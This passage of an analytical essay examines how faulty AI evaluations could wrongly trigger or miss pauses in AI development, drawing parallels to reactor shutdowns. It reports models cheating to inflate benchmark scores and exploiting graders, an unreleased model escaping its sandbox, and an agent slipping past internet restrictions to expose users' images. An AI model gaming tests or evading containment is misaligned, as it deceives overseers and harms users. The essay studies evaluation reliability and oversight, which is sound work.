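The known types of fault are split fairly evenly between those that lower scores and those that raise them. Tests that were too strict, unreliable tasks and Epoch AI's old set-up lowered scores. Tests that were too lenient and exposure to solutions raised them, as does cheating that testers don't detect. METR's curve-fitting mistake helped strong models and hurt weak ones.

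For the strongest models, errors that raise scores now seem larger than errors that lower them. The top score on SWE-bench Verified is 13 points higher than should be possible given the benchmark's defective tests, and cheating could have multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by 24. METR also found that most reasonable alternatives to its curve would shorten recent models' time horizons. Older and weaker models probably lost more from strict tests and poor scaffolds than they gained from cheating.

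None of the evaluators cited here counted how many faults made tests too strict and how many made them too lenient, and a simple count would partly reflect which results people had checked. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find ones that were too lenient. METR's maintainers reviewed code that had passed, so they could find only tests that were too lenient. AI companies also have more reason to investigate failures, which make their models look bad, than passes.

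Checking random samples of both passes and failures from the same evaluation would give a fairer estimate. If reviewers checked 300 of each by hand, they could measure an error rate near one in six to within about 4 percentage points.

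## Could such a fault wrongly trigger a pause in AI development?

A faulty evaluation could contribute to an unnecessary pause, but in late 2026 it would have to mislead people first. A reactor's logic circuits insert the control rods automatically, whereas none of the pause triggers described below automatically halts AI development in response to an evaluation score.

### Who decides to stop

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes the safety frameworks that some AI developers have published. Under these frameworks, a developer names capabilities in advance, tests for them, and uses the results in decisions about developing or releasing a model. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, notes that such if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations. A wrong score would therefore reach the people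 making these decisions, but they could still question it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models. No single test result could have produced that forecast, but a fault that inflated a whole series of scores could have made it too high.

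In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a general pause but proposes laws that could stop or delay particular work. The government could block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, but only through a defined administrative process. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants a qualified agency to run capability thresholds and block models that reach one without matching improvements in safety and security. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are hard to avoid because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

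Amodei also proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

The 14-day wait would be the easiest of these measures to start by mistake, since one inflated score could make an ordinary model look like an advance. The mistake would do little harm, because the company could still use the model for safety and security work.

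### A proposed limit with a number

OpenAI's plan is closer to a reactor setpoint. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, they name no government role or means of enforcement. Eight days earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

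Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. A model reads text in fragments called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the larger the penalty. Loss is the average penalty per token, so lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems.

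*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the plan as one that each company would carry out individually. The company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit could be a precise number, but the company's staff would still have to stop the training run and judge whether monitoring had improved enough to continue.

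A precise number can also be wrong. Suppose companies agreed not to go below a loss of 0.76, and one model's penalties on a sample of code add up to 800. If its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits the sample into 1,000 tokens, the loss is

800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.80

and training can continue. If engineers switch to a tokenizer that produces 1,100 shorter tokens and the total penalty stays the same, the loss becomes

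800 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 0.73

which crosses the limit although the model predicts the code no better than before. A tokenizer with longer tokens would have the opposite effect and could hide a real improvement.

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. The researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the published curve was a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

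A larger problem is that a limit on loss could miss a dangerous model. Loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, and doesn't capture what a model gains later from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on the combined capability index in Kaplan's post. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a score of 149 for the later o3, which has roughly the same loss. A limit on loss alone would have treated all three models alike. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

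Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates this gap for models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

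### What has caused pauses so far

The pauses companies have disclosed followed incidents or management decisions. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later disclosed a pause in September, covering the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The two reports may describe the same pause.

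*Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says, citing TechCrunch, that the September pause followed a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached public chatbot services, which exposed users' images.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No specific incident prompted the delay. In an earlier post, Parekh reports that Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

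None of these accounts attributes a pause to a faulty evaluation, but such a cause could have gone unreported because the companies chose what to say about their reasons. Reactor operators, by contrast, have to file a written report on the cause of a shutdown, which is how the faults at Browns Ferry and Susquehanna became public.

### False alarms from repeated testing

Even with a perfect grader, chance will occasionally push a score over a limit. Take the trigger from the previous section, set at 50 per cent, and a test of 100 tasks. A model that truly solves 40 per cent of such tasks will pass 50 or more about 2.7 per cent of the time. That seems tolerable for one test, but a developer may test many abilities in many versions of a model. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

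1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁰ ≈ 42 per cent

The chance is lower if the tests tend to rise and fall together, as tests of related abilities do.

A simple remedy is to repeat any test that reaches the limit, using new tasks, and act only if the second result reaches it too. To one more decimal place, the chance of a single false alarm is 2.71 per cent, so both results are false alarms with a probability of 0.0271², or about 0.000734. Over 20 tests, this gives

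1 − (1 − 0.000734)²⁰ ≈ 1.5 per cent

Requiring a second test to confirm the first makes missed trips somewhat more likely, because a dangerous model can now avoid a trip by scoring below the threshold on either test. Confirmation also works only if the second test does not share the first one's faults. The table adds the faulty grader from the previous section, which makes a model with a true score of 40 per cent appear to score 50 per cent.

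| True success rate | Grader | Reaches the limit once | Reaches it twice in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Sound | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| 60% | Sound | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| 40% | Passes one in six failures | 54% | 29% |

A confirmed false alarm is about 400 times as likely with the faulty grader as with a sound one. Over 20 tests with the faulty grader, at least one confirmed false alarm is practically certain.

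Even the 29 per cent figure assumes that the grader's mistakes are random. Many defects are in particular tasks and recur whenever someone reuses those tasks. For example, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a once-standard test of general knowledge, contain errors. Those errors would produce the same wrong marks if the test were run again.

Checking by another method works much better. In the example, about ten of the 50 passes are wrong. If reviewers examined 20 of the passes by hand, they would have a 99.7 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong one. If they examined all 50, the score would fall back to 40 per cent.

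### Testing the reactor lessons

The two pumps at Browns Ferry failed together because their controllers shared a network. AI evaluations can similarly share a grader, a scaffold or a set of containers. Suppose a company tests a model's abilities in programming, hacking and AI research, and all three scores jump. If one program graded all three tests, a single fault may have caused all three jumps, though managers might reasonably take them as three separate pieces of evidence.

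Under OpenAI's proposal, each company would measure loss on its own private code, so a leak of test data into one company's training would not affect the others' results. But nobody could compare the results, since, as Kaplan notes, each company's figures are on a different scale. The Rupture Brief observes that OpenAI's essay of 30 November names no outside verifier.

Hatch scrammed after an update had an effect its engineer didn't know about. Similarly, Epoch AI's scores for unchanged models rose when it upgraded its testing software. Evaluators can catch this by keeping an old model as a reference and running it through the new software before testing anything else. If its score moves from 44 to 51 per cent, the software caused the change. A plant lacks this safeguard because it can't run the same reactor under two feedwater controllers at once to compare them.

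The effect of missing data depends on what the test measures. In a capability test, treating missing data as failure tends to cause a missed trip. For example, if a model can solve 55 per cent of 100 tasks, but 15 tasks crash before they start and the software records them as failures, the model will pass only about 47 and stay below the 50 per cent trigger.

A test of safeguards works the other way. Suppose a company may continue training only while its monitoring catches at least 95 per cent of planted sabotage attempts. The monitoring actually catches 96 per cent, but the records of five attempts in 100 go missing and count as undetected. The measured rate is then about 91 per cent, and training stops although the monitoring meets the requirement. Limits like OpenAI's, which a company may cross only when its monitoring is good enough, would be vulnerable to this kind of false alarm.

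Both reactor shutdowns began outside the safety equipment, a lesson that applies only partly to AI development. A company that checked its evaluation software but not its internet restrictions could be forced to pause by an incident like the one at OpenAI. But that incident differs from a frozen pump controller because the agent itself exploited the gap in the restrictions. Its behaviour was a reason for concern, so the pause wasn't spurious. A closer parallel would be a broken logging system that prevented staff from seeing what a harmless model was doing, so they stopped it as a precaution.

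### Where the comparison fails

AI capability has no agreed unit, unlike a reactor's water level, which has one true value that several instruments can measure independently. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating.

The amount of computing a company uses is the nearest thing AI has to a physical measurement. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the hours their chips spend on each job and limit the share spent on making AI more capable. They think robust auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to evade the limit. Someone would still have to decide which jobs count as capability research.

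The amount of computation used to train a model is also a poor guide to what it can do. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, so a trigger set at that level would have missed them.

Engineers also know roughly which conditions are dangerous in a reactor, so they can calculate the margin between a setpoint and uncovered fuel. Nobody can do the same for AI. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The limit that triggers a pause can therefore be in the wrong place even when the score is accurate.

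Even eight years of event reports from the whole US fleet left it uncertain how often digital faults trip reactors. Only a few pauses in AI development are public, far too few to estimate how often a trigger would wrongly cause one.

AI developers have more time than reactor operators to check whether an alarm is false. At Hatch, the backup systems could not have kept up with the boiling at full power, so nobody could have waited to confirm the signal. Training a large model takes weeks or months. If a score crosses a limit on Monday, a company can suspend the run, examine the transcripts, and resume from a saved copy on Friday if the score was wrong. This advantage would shrink if AI began to improve itself quickly with little human involvement.

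A longer pause could be harder to undo. Browns Ferry and Hatch were each shut down for about two days, whereas Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks. A government order might take longer to lift than the fault takes to find, because the agency would need to confirm that the score was wrong.

A scram also puts a reactor into a condition that operators understand well. When one AI company pauses development, its existing models remain in use and its competitors keep working. Unlike the water measured by a level gauge, a model can exploit its grader, and a company that measures its own model has a commercial interest in the result.

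### Which error is the greater danger?

One view is that false alarms could discredit a trigger before it is needed. Ye notes that operators of industrial plants may bypass a safety function after too many spurious trips, and an AI company has stronger reasons to bypass a pause trigger. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost". If a company stopped for six weeks because of a broken grader while its rivals continued, its managers would probably demand a higher limit or more freedom to ignore it. The present arrangements would make that easy, since Parekh reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

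In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a "blunder", and is more open to adjusting the speed of development. On that view, a pause triggered by an error would be especially hard to defend, because it would have the drawbacks of a pause without a reason for one.

However, the delay itself may be small. Lifland's group modelled Anthropic's six-week postponement and estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since other research continues, though they think this is a slight underestimate. A false alarm would therefore mainly harm trust and competitive position rather than progress.

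Others worry more about missed trips. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider how to classify computing work under a limit on capability research. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit. The limit would slow a company without stopping it, so overcounting would do less damage than a wrongly triggered pause.

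METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic provide some evidence for this concern. In October, METR examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly due to the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

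In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, faster progress means that reason will stop applying sooner.

Tests that could show a model is safely below a limit are also becoming scarce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the leading companies justify releasing models partly by arguing that the risk can't exceed a certain level. A test can't support that argument once a model gets nearly everything right, because it no longer shows how much more the model could do.

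A missed trip seems more dangerous than a spurious one under the current arrangements. Inflated scores may well be more common for the strongest models, but when a score is above a limit, managers have good reason to look for a mistake before they stop an expensive training run, and they usually have time to find it. A score that is wrongly below the limit prompts no such search, so training continues. Companies could reduce this imbalance by checking results just below a limit as carefully as results above it.
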